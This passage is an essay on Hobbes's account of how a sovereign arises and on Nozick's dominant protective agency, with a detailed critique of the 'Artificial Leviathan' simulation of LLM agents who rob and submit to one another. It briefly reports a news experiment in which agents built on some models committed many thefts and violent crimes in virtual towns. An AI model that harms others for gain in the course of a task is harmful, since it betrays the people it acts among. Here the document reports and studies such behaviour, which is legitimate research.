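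Hobbes had described a different order of events in *The Elements of Law*, in a passage Mikelman quotes. There, the people are already sovereign, as a democracy, when they vote to transfer their power to one man. Those who lose the vote already owe obedience to the assembly. In *Leviathan*, there is no sovereign when the voting starts, so the original covenant alone has to bind the losers.

In the published version of the paper (2001), Vanderschraaf argues that institution can lead to essentially the same result as acquisition. Hobbes wants that conclusion because he thinks both kinds of sovereign have the same rights. But if force would have produced much the same commonwealth, agreement is a weak way to justify the sovereign's power. Vanderschraaf suggests dropping Hobbes's premise that absolute monarchy is the best form of government. The parties might then institute a democracy. If they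 all belong to the sovereign assembly, they don't have to pick a person to rule, though the assembly still needs a way to make its minority comply.

### Who keeps the first covenant

People make the founding covenant before there is a sovereign to punish them for breaking it. Eggers thinks Hobbes didn't need to escape this circle. Hobbes partly answers the problem in chapter 14, where he says that the right in a contract passes when the parties agree, even if their words refer to the future. Ben and Dora can therefore give up their rights without either going first. But they must also obey Ann next month, when it may be inconvenient, and Hobbes says that "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word".

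Hampton answers that people who can't trust one another in ordinary dealings may still find it rational to obey a sovereign. In Zenzinger's summary, Ben and Dora face a sovereign whom people have already chosen, and each must surrender or refuse. Each ranks joint surrender first, surrendering alone second and joint refusal third. Refusing alone is last because the lone refuser faces the sovereign and the other person combined. With these preferences, Ben should surrender whatever Dora does, and Zenzinger accepts that even short-sighted people would see this.

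The ranking assumes that the sovereign is already strong enough to protect Ben if he surrenders alone. But on the first day Ann may have no strength. Surrendering alone would then leave Ben open to attack, so he should surrender only if he expects Dora to surrender too.

Obedience is then a convention, a pattern that each person follows because enough others follow it, as drivers keep to one side of the road. Suppose Ann demands a tribute of 1 from each of her nine subjects, and anyone who refuses loses 3 if at least four of the others help her punish the refusal. A subject who expects all eight others to help her will pay, but one who expects fewer than four to help will refuse, because there would be no punishment. Universal obedience and universal disobedience are both stable, so Ann's power depends on what her subjects expect of one another.

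Gregory Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), shows that a tyrant whom every subject hates can stay in power if each subject obeys out of fear that the others will enforce the tyrant's orders. A convention of obedience can therefore produce a dominant agent whom nobody has authorized.

Vanderschraaf also rejects the objection that people who institute a commonwealth would have no decisive reason to comply, and thinks choosing the sovereign is the harder problem. The two problems are connected, because a public choice can create the expectations that make compliance sensible. If nine people vote in the same room, they all see who won, and they all see that the others saw it. Private agreements are less useful for this because each person takes part in only 8 of the 36 and doesn't witness the other 28. Ben may know that Carl and Dora have both accepted Ann without knowing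 whether they have told each other, so he can't be sure that either expects the other to help her. A simulation that allows only private deals leaves out this way of establishing a ruler.

Expectations of help also have to be true. Everyone wants Ann to catch robbers, but each would prefer somebody else to take the risk of helping her. Hampton denies that this is simply a prisoner's dilemma. Zenzinger illustrates the point with a version of David Hume's example of neighbours draining a meadow, in which three people would benefit and two must work. Similarly, suppose Ann needs two people out of three to arrest a robber. Ben should go if exactly one other person is going, because the arrest then depends on him. He should stay at home if nobody else is going, because he would fail alone, or if both of the others are going, because they can manage without him.

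That is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which helping would never be in a person's own interest, but one person's help is less likely to be decisive as the population grows. Suppose Ann needs five guards from a population of nine, and each of the eight people other than Ben is as likely to serve as not. Ben's help is decisive 27 percent of the time. If she needs 501 guards from 1,001 people, it is decisive about 2.5 percent of the time. The three neighbours also still have to settle who stays at home, which is another battle of the sexes.

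Paying the guards would help, and Hobbes says that people who grant someone sovereignty also grant the right to raise money for soldiers. But that right doesn't make anybody pay, and Ann needs guards to collect the first tax. *Contemporary Hobbesian Contractarianism* (1987), a dissertation on Hampton, Kavka and David Gauthier, finds collective action problems of this kind at several levels of Hobbesian theories. The convention account explains quite well why people keep obeying a ruler who already has guards, but it explains less well how a ruler with only a vote gets the first ones. A small band of loyal followers would solve that problem, but a leader who already has one could take power by conquest, without a vote.

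### A protector nobody chose

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) describes how a single protector might arise without a vote or a covenant among the subjects. He starts from John Locke's state of nature, where people have moral rights even without a government. They first band together to defend one another, but being always on call is inconvenient, so some people go into business selling protection to others. Each contract is vertical, between a client and a firm, but the client buys protection rather than submitting to a threat.

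Sooner or later, clients of two firms have a dispute and the firms disagree about who is in the right. Nozick considers three outcomes:

- One firm always wins the fights. The loser's clients are badly protected, so they move to the winner.
- Each firm wins near its own base. People move house or change firms until each territory has one protector.
- The firms are evenly matched. To avoid constant fighting, they agree to obey a common court when they disagree.

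Nozick argues that in each case almost everybody in an area ends up under one system that judges disputes and enforces rights. He calls this an invisible-hand explanation, meaning that a pattern that looks designed results from the actions of people who didn't intend it. He compares it to the emergence of money in a barter economy, where people accept goods they expect others to accept and end up with a common currency without ever agreeing to have one.

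Ordinary markets often support many sellers, so Nozick has to explain why the market for protection wouldn't. His argument depends on protection being a relative good. The worth of a protector depends on how strong other people's protectors are, whereas a loaf of bread is useful whatever the neighbours buy. Suppose one firm has 600 clients and another 400, and the larger usually wins. If 100 of the smaller firm's clients switch, the remaining 300 are worse protected than before, although their contracts haven't changed, and they have more reason to leave. Nozick calls this a "declining spiral", and Mises Wire calls the movement of clients to the winner "cascading". The process resembles Hampton's ballots, in which voters desert their favourites for the leading candidate, except that the clients only want good protection and needn't care whether anyone comes to rule.

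Only the first of Nozick's outcomes gives a single dominant agent over the whole population. Separate territories have several protectors, and Nozick expects their borders to be about as violent as those between states. A common court is created by a treaty between firms. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, explains that Nozick treats such an alliance as effectively one dominant agency. Treating it this way may be fair if the question is whether people live under a common legal system, but it doesn't show that one agent would come to command the others.

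The main objection is that the competing firms might never merge into anything like a state. The economist Murray Rothbard thought that private firms could supply protection as they supply other goods in a free market. According to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia: Individualist Anarchism vs Minimal State*, Rothbard and Nozick both recognize that most clients want their disputes settled peacefully and, in general, justly. A firm that fights often is expensive and dangerous for its own clients. Rothbard therefore thinks that firms can keep one another in check and remain separate and stable, with no state above them. If a small firm can get disputes settled fairly through arbitration, its clients don't need the strongest protector, and the spiral may never begin. Warren goes further, arguing that Nozick's attempt to justify the state "fails at every step".

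Nozick assumes the firms try in good faith to respect people's rights. Other firms might unite against one that didn't, or people might boycott its clients, though Nozick doubts a boycott would do much. A firm that plundered openly would have a harder time than a state does, because its victims wouldn't feel any duty to obey it or fight for it.

Rothbard's objection is strongest when the firms are similar in size, because each has good reason to obey the court and avoid a damaging war. It is weaker against a firm that already wins nearly every fight, since that firm can ignore a ruling it dislikes. Its rivals' clients will notice that the court can't protect them.

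## The Artificial Leviathan simulation: rules, results and weaknesses

In Nozick's account, clients can leave a protector who serves them badly. Dai and colleagues simulated a harsher arrangement, in which a victim who yields to a robber gains the robber's protection but can never leave. In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under the same superior.

Dai and colleagues presented the simulation at a workshop on AI behavioural science in 2024, shortly after posting it as a preprint, and were still revising the text in 2026. They kept the original language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was released in 2023 and is now several generations old.

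### The agents and their world

Nine agents each start with 10 units of land and 2 units of food, and each eats 1 unit of food a day. An agent can start one action a day, but it has to respond every time another agent's action targets it. There are four actions:

- Farm: the agent harvests food equal to its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1.
- Rob: the agent tries to take food or land from another, who can resist or concede.
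- Trade: the agent offers food or land in exchange for some of another's, who can accept or reject.
- Donate: the agent gives food or land away. No agent did this in any run.

There is little scarcity at the start of the simulation, although Dai and colleagues describe the result as conflict under scarcity. An agent that keeps its 10 units of land harvests an average of 5 units of food a day, five times what it eats, with only a one in ten chance of harvesting less than it needs. No agent has to rob to survive until another agent has taken its land or food.

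The agents fight mainly because of the desires written into their prompt. It describes each agent as self-centred, fond of food and eager for glory in the form of a high social position. Land, food and victories in battle raise an agent's position. One passage ranks glory above self-preservation and says the agent would rather die than suffer slander. Hobbes, by contrast, put the fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace.

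The program also gives each agent random scores for aggressiveness, covetousness and strength. Each agent's memory holds the last 30 events it took part in. At the average rates of robbery and trade before a ruler emerges, an agent takes part in about one and a half events a day, so its memory covers roughly 20 days.

Strength decides fights. If Ann's strength is *a* and Ben's is *b*, the chance that Ann wins is the logistic function of the difference:

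P(Ann wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Strength averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If Ann has 0.9 and Ben has 0.5, she wins 60 percent of their fights. In a typical group of nine, the strongest agent would beat the weakest only about 64 percent of the time. Dai and colleagues kept the strengths similar so that one powerful agent wouldn't take over too early, and the result is close to the rough equality that Hobbes assumed. Luck also matters a lot. Ann has a 6 percent chance of losing three fights in a row to Ben, and repeated defeats lead an agent to concede.

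### From threat to concession

Suppose it is day 8 and Ann's turn. The program sends the model her scores, her memories, and the food and land of every agent, followed by the list of actions. The descriptions of these actions make robbery sound better than farming. Farming brings food but no status, while a successful robbery "will often get you more food and higher social position". The prompt also frees Ann from "any ethical considerations". The model replies that Ann will rob Ben of 3 units of food, and gives a reason.

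The program now asks the model to respond as Ben, who can resist or concede. The prompt frames this as a comparison between the value of resisting, which rises with Ben's desire for glory and his chance of winning, and the value of conceding, which equals his desire for peace. But the same prompt also largely determines the answer. Under its instructions, Ben wouldn't want to concede if he has "never lost to this agent before", and conceding becomes the correct choice only after he has lost to Ann many times.

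So Ben resists. The program uses the formula to pick the winner, Ann. She takes the food and gains social position, while Ben loses both. The model then writes a memory of the fight for each of them. Dai and colleagues print a sample memory from a robber whose victim fought back and won. The robber gained nothing and recorded that "my social position dropped 1 unit".

Ann robs Ben again on days 11, 13 and 16, and wins each time. When she threatens him on day 18, he has four defeats in his memory, and the model's output is that he concedes. Ann takes what she wanted and becomes his superior. Ben's later prompts include an instruction that he "must always accept their actions", meaning Ann's. Her prompts now describe Ben's food and land as effectively hers.

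The concession has these effects:

- It is permanent. Ben has no action that would end it.
- It is exclusive. Ben can't submit to anybody else while Ann is his superior.
- It removes his right to refuse. When Ann robs Ben or proposes a trade, he has to accept.
- It passes upwards. If Ann later concedes to Carl, she and all her subordinates become subordinates of Carl, and she loses her own position as a superior.

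Under the last rule, inherited submission, Ben can acquire a new superior without fighting or making any decision. Dai and colleagues call the final outcome the authorization of a sovereign, although the program records only who has yielded to whom.

In return, the superior is supposed to protect the subordinate. Ben reads that Ann will punish outsiders who rob him and fellow subordinates who cheat him in a trade. Ann reads that she should protect her subordinates and may punish those who exploit them. But the four actions don't include defending or punishing. If Dora robs Ben, Ann can apparently retaliate only by robbing Dora, which would use up Ann's action for the day and which Dora could resist. Ann therefore has little means of providing the protection described in Ben's prompt.

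### What happened in the runs

Dai and colleagues set three tests for a Hobbesian outcome. Robbery should be common at the start, the agents should concede to one another until one is superior to all the rest, and robbery should then fall while successful trade rises. The four baseline runs passed all three. In the run they plot day by day, robbery at first made up more than 60 percent of actions. It declined as agents conceded to one another, and by day 21 all the agents had the same superior.

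For a broader comparison, they averaged behaviour across 85 runs, including runs in which they changed some settings. The table gives each kind of action as a share of all the robberies, trade offers and farming that agents started.

| Action | Before all agents had one superior | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 0.391 | 0.037 |
| Resisted robbery | 0.312 | 0.010 |
| Farming | 0.477 | 0.737 |
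| Trade offer | 0.132 | 0.228 |
| Accepted trade | 0.044 | 0.068 |

In a population of nine, these rates mean about seven robberies every two days before the change and one every three days after it. Resisted robberies fall from nearly three a day to one every eleven days. The "before" column covers the whole period until the last agent came under the single superior, so it mixes the early fighting among independent agents with a later stage when some already had superiors.

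The share of robbery falls by about 0.35, which is a large decline. The shares of robbery, farming and trade offers must add up to 1, so farming and trade together have to rise by the same amount, and their combined rise is not a separate finding. The table does add information about how that rise was split, with about three quarters going to farming.

The trade figures are weaker evidence of cooperation than Dai and colleagues suggest when they describe a shift towards "mutually beneficial exchange". Agents accepted about 33 percent of trade offers before the change and about 30 percent afterwards, though one would expect the rate to rise if security had made them trust one another more. Completed trades increased only because agents made more offers. Some of the later trades were also compulsory, since a subordinate can't reject an offer from its superior.

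The ruler was fairly mild. In a population of nine, it takes one action in nine, or about 0.111 of the total. Unresisted robberies made up only about 0.027 of actions, so even if the ruler had committed all of them, it would have robbed its subjects on about one day in four. This restraint is probably due partly to the prompt, where the ruler, unlike Hobbes's sovereign, reads that robbing subordinates will succeed but "will not get you more fame".

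### Memory

Dai and colleagues varied the length of memory from the usual 30 events to 20, 10, and a single day. Agents with longer memories came under one superior sooner. The correlation between memory length and the number of days this took was −0.38 across 83 runs, so memory length accounts for about 15 percent of the variation between runs. They attribute this to an agent with a long memory being able to see that it keeps losing, and so recognising earlier that conceding would be better.

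A simpler explanation is that the prompt tells Ben to concede only after he has lost to Ann many times. If his memory holds only one day, he can remember at most two defeats by her, because each agent starts only one action a day. Even if he has lost to her on ten different days, he faces each robbery remembering few or no losses. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the tendency fits the prompt's instruction not to yield readily. The result therefore shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo follows the instruction reasonably well, and gives little reason to think that forgetful agents would resist for longer under a different prompt.

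"Artificial Leviathan" also gives conflicting accounts of what happens when agents have a one-day memory. The results section reports that the agents took more than 90 days on average to come under one superior. The discussion says that a commonwealth "is not achieved" in the same setting, and that agents keep attacking until their resources run out and they have to concede. Perhaps some runs ended with one superior and others didn't. The difference matters because a delay of 70 days would suggest that memory speeds up the process, while a failure to come under one superior would suggest that the process depends on memory.

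In another variation, they deleted an agent's memories whenever it took on a new social role. The population then took 36 days to come under one superior, compared with 21 in the baseline. Dai and colleagues attribute the delay to the agents' lack of experience in judging whether resistance would succeed. The rule about past defeats could explain how this happens. When Ann becomes Ben's superior, she forgets her earlier losses to Carl. If Carl then robs her, she fights as though he had never beaten her, and the two groups don't merge until she has lost to him several more times.

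### Sampling

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called top-p limits the choice to the most probable words, taking just enough of them for their combined probability to reach p. Suppose the model gives Ben a 70 percent chance of resisting and a 30 percent chance of conceding. With top-p at 1, he concedes about three times in ten, but with top-p at 0.5 he never concedes, because the probability of "resist" alone is already above 0.5.

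When Dai and colleagues lowered top-p, one superior took longer to emerge, and sometimes none did. At 0.5, the agents only robbed one another and resisted. The prompts were meant to make the most probable reply also the most rational one, so by that standard, the more rational agents stayed at war. This fits poorly with Hobbes's argument that reason leads people out of the state of nature. In this simulation, leaving it seems to depend partly on agents giving less probable replies, and because a concession is permanent, an agent only has to give such a reply once. Dai and colleagues suggest that the more predictable agents might also have converged in longer runs.

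Artificial Leviathan reports that a top-p close to 1 produced nonsense. Agents tried to "party" or to "inherit", neither of which was an available action. One wanted to inherit land and food from its previous self. Yet 1 is also the listed default for the other runs, including the baseline. Either the nonsense was rare enough not to matter, or the description of the settings contains a mistake. Without knowing which, it is hard to tell how much randomness the main results contain.

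### How much of the peace comes from the ruler

The fall in resisted robbery is partly a direct effect of the rules. Nine agents form 72 possible pairs of robber and target. Once Ann rules the other eight, they can't resist her, so robbery can't be resisted in 8 of those pairs. If the program also bars them from robbing her, that removes another 8. The remaining 56 pairs are between subordinates, who can still rob and resist one another. If agents had kept robbing as often as before and picked targets evenly, these rules would have reduced resisted robbery by about 22 percent. The actual reduction was 97 percent, so most of it must have another cause.

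One likely cause is the change in the prompt. When Ben concedes, he starts reading that Ann protects his land, that she will punish cheats, and that he is familiar with everyone else in his group. These are reasons to stop fighting, and Ben gets them even if Ann never protects him or punishes anyone. Agents may therefore become peaceful because they have a ruler or because they have read that they are safe, and the two occur together in every run.

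The passage of time is another possible cause. In the general prompt, every agent reads that "in the beginning" it can gain food by robbing, and that it should rob more after ten days if robbery has proved more effective than farming. It also reads that it wants to try activities it has done less often. An agent that follows this advice will start with robbery and move on to farming and trade, even without a ruler. Because the period under one superior always comes last, comparing early and late behaviour can't separate the effect of the ruler from that of the advice.

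Dai and colleagues have no control group and compare each population only with itself at an earlier time. One useful control would be a population with the same prompts but no option to concede. If robbery were still common there on day 40, the evidence that the ruler reduced it would be much stronger. Another control would keep the concessions but leave out the sentences about protection and punishment, so that subordinates had to learn from experience whether their superior was useful to them.

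The high level of robbery at the start has a similar weakness. It meets the first test, but the agents had read that robbery brings status, that ethics don't restrain them, and that robbing is a way to get food at the beginning, so it would have been surprising if they had mostly farmed.

Some evidence suggests that agents respond to experience. Robbers waited longer before their next robbery if their victim had resisted than if the victim had given in, and the difference was statistically significant. Dai and colleagues interpret this as learning, since an easy success encourages another attempt. But the comparison covers all stages of the simulation, including robberies of subordinates by superiors. Those victims never resist, so some of the difference may come from the relative rank of robber and victim.

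### How robust the single ruler is

Four baseline runs with the same outcome are limited evidence. If only half of such populations ended with one superior, all four runs would still do so about 6 percent of the time. The variations provide more support. Dai and colleagues tried populations of 5 and 15 agents as well as 9, and changed the average or the spread of the agents' traits, usually with three runs for each new value. Population size had no strong effect on behaviour. In three further runs they drew the traits from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one, and the results again met their tests.

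Most of the traits made little difference. More than 60 percent of the correlations between the altered settings and the measured behaviour were smaller than 0.1, both before and after one superior emerged. Dai and colleagues treat this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the numbers had little effect on the model's output. They suggest something similar when they say that language models may not respond much to individual words or phrases.

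The agents' covetousness scores may also have been hard to interpret. The prompt gives the range as 1.1 to 1.6, but the program draws the scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 5. Unless the 5 is a misprint, only about 4 percent of agents would have a score within the range, and some would have a negative one. We can't learn much from varying covetousness if the model had no sensible way to interpret the scores.

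Dai and colleagues also say that all three tests held across their variations, but they report that a low top-p could prevent convergence and that a one-day memory prevented it. The averages across 85 runs can't resolve this inconsistency, because a population that never came under one superior has no period afterwards to measure.

More importantly, the reported variations changed the agents' memory, number and temperament but not the rules of concession. A subordinate could never leave, and a defeated superior always brought its followers along. These two rules do the most to produce a single ruler, so the variations changed the factors least likely to prevent one.

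The printed prompts are also unclear about whether anyone may rob a superior. They state that a subordinate "cannot initiate any action against your superior" and, a few lines later, that its actions may target only members of its group, "including your superior". These instructions are compatible if "against" refers only to robbery, so that a subordinate may still offer its superior a trade, but the model had to infer this. The general prompt also has a line permitting agents to rob superiors. That line probably applies only to independent agents, because it refers to "independent individuals like you". If subordinates received it too, their orders directly conflicted, and subjects could have robbed their ruler.

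### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the simulation on a current model. Dai and colleagues used only nine agents because GPT-3.5 Turbo was too slow for large groups and a more sophisticated model was even slower. They did not expect these limits to disappear soon, but speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), for example, tested eleven models in groups with unequal power, although the researchers put the dominant agent in place themselves instead of letting one emerge.

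The choice of model would probably matter. According to 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese news report, the New York company Emergence AI built five identical virtual towns with ten agents each and let them run for up to 15 days. The agents needed to earn a digital currency to survive and had more than 120 tools, some of which allowed theft and violence. Only the underlying models differed. The Claude agents committed no crimes, and all of them survived. The Grok agents committed 183 crimes and were all dead within four days. The Gemini agents committed 683 crimes, but none died. The GPT agents committed 2 crimes and died within a week because they discussed cooperation and neglected to earn a living.

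With one town for each model, these results can't establish how each model usually behaves, but they make it risky to generalise from GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the simulation by Dai and colleagues, agents can acquire a superior only through robbery, so a population as peaceful as the Claude town would never produce a ruler. A newer model might still rob if its prompt encouraged robbery as strongly as the one Dai and colleagues used, but it might also calculate early on that farming yields five times what it needs. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) calls for robust validation protocols and standardised measures in social simulations with LLM agents. Running the same rules on several models would be an obvious start.

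### The replies to oversimplification and overinterpretation

Dai and colleagues accept that they have simplified Hobbes. Instead of a full capacity for fearing death, deliberating about the distant future, or reasoning about justice and obligation, their agents have a few numbers and some descriptions of desires. They therefore claim to have found "a structurally Hobbesian dynamic", not to have reconstructed Hobbes's psychology. On this view, the simulation is worthwhile if conflict leads to submission and submission leads to peace, even if the agents' motives are much cruder than people's.

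*Artificial Leviathan* describes its method as an experimental probe, not a rigorous test of evolutionary psychology, from which it took the descriptions of the agents' desires. The paper can't explain exactly how the model gets from a prompt to a particular action, or guarantee that the model will follow the prompt. But it argues that partly unpredictable agents have an advantage: they make the society less scripted, so any order that emerges comes from many separate decisions that nobody coordinated.

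The first reply is reasonable about psychology, since a model of traffic can be useful without describing what drivers feel. But it makes the claim depend on the simulation's structure, much of which the programmers wrote themselves. The agents decided whom to rob and when to give in, while the programmers made giving in permanent and set the rule that a superior's defeat transfers all of its followers.

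The second reply has a similar limit. Unpredictable decisions can leave open how a single ruler emerges and who it is, perhaps Ann in one run and Carl in another, while the rules still make a single ruler likely. Dai and colleagues are also less cautious in their conclusion. They write that the agents' actions "closely align" with Hobbes's predictions and that this similarity indicates the potential of LLM agents for simulating societies. The agents' behaviour would be better evidence for that if they had been free to leave a superior and had chosen to stay.

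## Whether yielding to a robber authorizes a sovereign

Hobbes thinks a conqueror can become a sovereign with the same rights as one whom people choose, provided that the conquered make the right kind of promise. So the ruler in the simulation could be a sovereign even though it began as a robber, depending on whether the other agents make that promise when they concede.

### Victory and covenant

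In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a commonwealth by acquisition as one in which people authorize all the actions of whoever has their lives and liberty in his power, "for fear of death, or bonds". They may do this together by a majority or "singly", so a ruler can gain subjects one at a time. Hobbes thinks this differs from a commonwealth by institution only in that people submit because they fear the sovereign himself, rather than one another. He says a monarch who rules one nation by election and another by conquest has no right to demand more from the conquered one.

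Winning a fight gives the victor none of these rights. Suppose Ann defeats Ben and locks him up. Ben owes her nothing, and Hobbes says he may break out and even kill her "justly". If Ben begs for mercy and Ann spares him for now, she has only put off deciding whether to kill him. Ben becomes what Hobbes calls a servant, with a duty to obey, when he promises not to run away or attack her and she trusts him to move about freely.

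Hobbes returns to the point at the end of the book, in *A Review, and Conclusion*, where he calls a man in chains "Overcome" but not "Conquered". A person becomes a conqueror's subject when, while free to submit, he consents by words or some other sufficient sign.

Under the promise, the master may use the servant's goods, labour, children and servants as he sees fit. Hobbes explains the covenant of obedience as "owning and authorizing whatsoever the master shall do", so a servant whom the master punishes for disobedience is the author of the punishment. But the promise need not cover what the master did before it was made. Hobbes warns conquerors against demanding approval of their past actions, because hardly any commonwealth began in a way anyone could justify in conscience. Ben can therefore authorize Ann's future actions without endorsing the robberies that led him to do so.

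### Why a promise made from fear binds

Hobbes gives several examples in chapter 14. A prisoner of war who promises a ransom, and whom the captor trusts to pay it, has to pay. A weak prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. Even within a commonwealth, someone who promises money to a thief owes it until the civil law cancels the debt. Applied to Ben, who promises to serve Ann if she spares his life, the argument runs roughly as follows:

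1. An act done from fear is still voluntary. In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes gives the example of a man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that the ship will sink. He does it willingly and could have refused.
2. People may covenant to do anything they could lawfully do without a covenant. Ben may serve Ann, so he may promise to serve her.
3. Ben gets something in return, namely his life.
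4. Ann performs first, by sparing him, so Ben can't excuse himself by saying that he doubts whether she will perform.
5. In the state of nature no law forbids Ben to keep the promise, and no judge can release him from it.
6. Ben therefore has to keep it, unless something new gives him reason to fear for his safety.

The fourth step is only partly true, since Ann could still kill Ben next week. Hobbes deals with this by saying that Ben owes her service only as long as she leaves him his life and bodily liberty.

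Hobbes also argues that fear does not cancel a promise. People institute a sovereign out of fear too, so if fear made covenants void, nobody in any commonwealth would have a duty to obey. But this shows only that fear does not void every covenant. If Ben accepts Ann as sovereign because he is afraid of Carl, Ann did not cause the fear, whereas if Ann holds the knife, she benefits from a promise that she made necessary. A rule that voided only promises made to the person issuing the threat would release Ben in the second case without releasing the subjects of instituted commonwealths.

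A Hobbesian can reply that such a rule would hurt the people it was meant to help, because Ann has less reason to let Ben live if she knows that his promise won't bind him. This is a good reply on behalf of someone already at her mercy. But if such promises bind, people have more reason to put others at their mercy in the first place.

### Locke's robber and Hume's ship

John Locke rejects coerced promises in the chapter on conquest in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argues that a robber who breaks into his house and forces him at dagger point to sign over his estate gains no title to it, and that an unjust conqueror has no better title. The crime is the same, he writes, whether a king or "some petty villain" commits it.

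Locke is talking about promises extorted by unlawful force. In Hobbes's state of nature, Ann's attack on Ben isn't unlawful, because she has a right to everything and has not yet covenanted to leave him alone. So the two philosophers disagree about what people own and owe before there is a government. Readers who think Ben already had a right to his grain will side with Locke, and the dagger example gives other readers no reason to change their minds. The two disagree less about promises made inside a commonwealth, where Hobbes lets the civil law cancel a promise to a thief.

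David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), raises a different objection to basing authority on consent. He observes that almost all governments began in usurpation or conquest, and that people at first obey a new ruler "more from fear and necessity" than from duty. Hobbes could accept this and reply that the frightened people consented, but Hume thinks a person consents only if he believes the matter depends on his choice. So a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages doesn't consent to a government by staying in the country. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left it.

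Ben, who surrenders to Ann to save his life, is like Hobbes's man at sea, who decides to throw his goods overboard when the danger comes. Ben's grandchildren, born under the rule of Ann's heirs, are more like Hume's sleeper, who wakes up at sea after others have decided for him. Hobbes says that people who live openly under a conqueror's protection have tacitly submitted, and he even supposes that an infant promises obedience to whoever feeds it. Hume seems right that this is no longer consent in any ordinary sense, but his objection has less force against a promise that a defeated person actually made.

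Hume also thinks that even a real promise would add nothing to the duty to obey. People should obey governments because society could not survive otherwise, and they should keep promises for the same reason, so "we gain nothing by resolving the one into the other". One answer is that the needs of society give Ben a reason to obey somebody, but don't determine whether he should obey Ann or Carl. Hume would often settle that by asking who already holds power. A better answer for Hobbes is that the promise makes Ben the author of what Ann does. The needs of society might give Ben a duty to obey her, but they would not make her acts his own.

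### Consent or power in fact held

*Leviathan* appeared two years after the execution of Charles I, while English writers were arguing about whether to obey the new regime. De facto theorists defended obedience to whoever held power. Hobbes can sound like one of them when he writes that his purpose was to show "the mutuall Relation between Protection and Obedience". Quentin Skinner's essay "Conquest and Consent" is a standard reference for reading Hobbes as a defender of submission to those in power, and Kinch Hoekstra, in "The De Facto Turn in Hobbes's Political Philosophy" (2004), examines how having power might give someone a right to rule.

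Hobbes linked protection to obedience before 1651, and his political argument stayed the same when he left the "Review, and Conclusion" out of the Latin translation of 1668. Brito Vieira therefore argues that the link was not a late concession to the new regime.

Worsnip, in *Hobbes and normative egoism*, puts more weight on the covenant. On this reading, people have only selfish reasons for making a covenant, but once made, it can require them to act against their own interest. Worsnip argues partly against Thomas Nagel, who held that "genuine moral obligation plays no part in Leviathan at all". Worsnip adds that Hobbes's notion of consent is exceptionally broad and includes much that we would call duress.

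Hobbes seems to require both power and consent for a subject to owe a sovereign obedience. A captive in chains is completely in the victor's power but owes him nothing. Someone who lives secretly in a conquered country is also within the conqueror's reach, but Hobbes classes him with spies and enemies, not subjects. Consent isn't enough either, because a willing subject's duty ends when the sovereign can no longer protect him. In an actual country, the difference between power and consent may be hard to see, because nearly everyone lives there openly and so counts as consenting. A simulation needs to track them separately, because a record of who can beat whom doesn't show who has accepted a ruler.

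### What the simulated subordinate agrees to

Dai and colleagues define a commonwealth in their simulation as a dominant agent that the others comply with. That definition doesn't require the others to authorize that agent, although they use the word "authorization" for the outcome.

The concession resembles a Hobbesian covenant in some ways. Ben chooses between two replies, CONCEDE and RESIST, after reading that he will become the robber's subordinate if he concedes. If Hobbes allowed that a program can have a will, he would accept this choice as a sign of Ben's will despite the threat. The rule that Ben cannot submit to a second superior also has a basis in chapter 14, where an earlier covenant voids a later one because nobody can give away the same right twice. When Ann reads that she controls all of Ben's land and food, her position is close to that of the master in chapter 20.

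It is less clear what Ben has agreed to. Dai and colleagues say they warned the agents that a concession is permanent, but the robbery prompt they print contains no such warning. Ben learns only afterwards that he has lost the right to resist and that another agent may take him over along with Ann. Perhaps a promise to be a subordinate covers whatever being a subordinate involves, but an agent's acceptance would be better evidence of what it agreed to if it had read the terms first.

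Ben's concession also differs from that of Hobbes's defeated soldier, who obeys in return for his life. Ann threatens only Ben's food or land, so in return for his obedience she owes him future protection. The concession is therefore a covenant in which each side has to trust the other, and Hobbes says either side may leave such a covenant in the state of nature on a new and reasonable suspicion. If Dora robs Ben the next morning and Ann does nothing, Ben has reason to leave, but the program's rules keep him as Ann's subordinate.

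On the checklist for authorization, the most serious gap is that Ben never owns what Ann does. He has to accept her actions towards him, but he isn't answerable for her actions towards others, such as robbing Dora. Ann also can't make a promise that Ben must keep, because an accepted trade takes effect at once and leaves nothing to deliver later. The agents never have an opportunity to act in one another's name.

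The concession also takes away more than Hobbes thought anyone could give up. Ben reads that he needs a unit of food to survive, but also that Ann may take any amount of his food and that he has "no right to resist or refuse". Hobbes's subjects could lawfully disobey an order to starve, but Ben has no right to refuse even if Ann takes his last unit.

Hobbes says that slaves who work in fetters "do it not of duty", but to avoid their taskmasters' cruelty. Ben can't break his promise to accept Ann's robberies, so his acceptance is no evidence that he is keeping it. He resembles a servant when he concedes, but after that he is more like a captive in chains.

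Ann has almost no means of protecting Ben, so protection exists mainly in the prompt. Dai and colleagues also didn't measure whether superiors protected their subordinates or helped them in any other way. Ben would keep submitting even if Ann could never help him, whereas a Hobbesian subject's obligation would end.

### Followers who change hands

Inherited submission has parallels in Hobbes, although it looks like the least Hobbesian of the rules. Ben can pass to Carl without doing anything, whereas Hobbes says in chapter 21 that nobody has an obligation "which ariseth not from some act of his own". But he also says in that chapter that if a defeated monarch submits to the victor, the monarch's subjects lose their old obligation and "become obliged to the victor". Likewise, in chapter 20 he gives a master control over his servant's servants.

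Authorization can reconcile these passages. If Ben has authorized everything Ann does, then her submission to Carl is also Ben's act, and it obligates him to Carl. This explanation works only if Ben has authorized Ann. A simulated Ben has merely lost the ability to resist her, so Carl gains control of him without his authorization.

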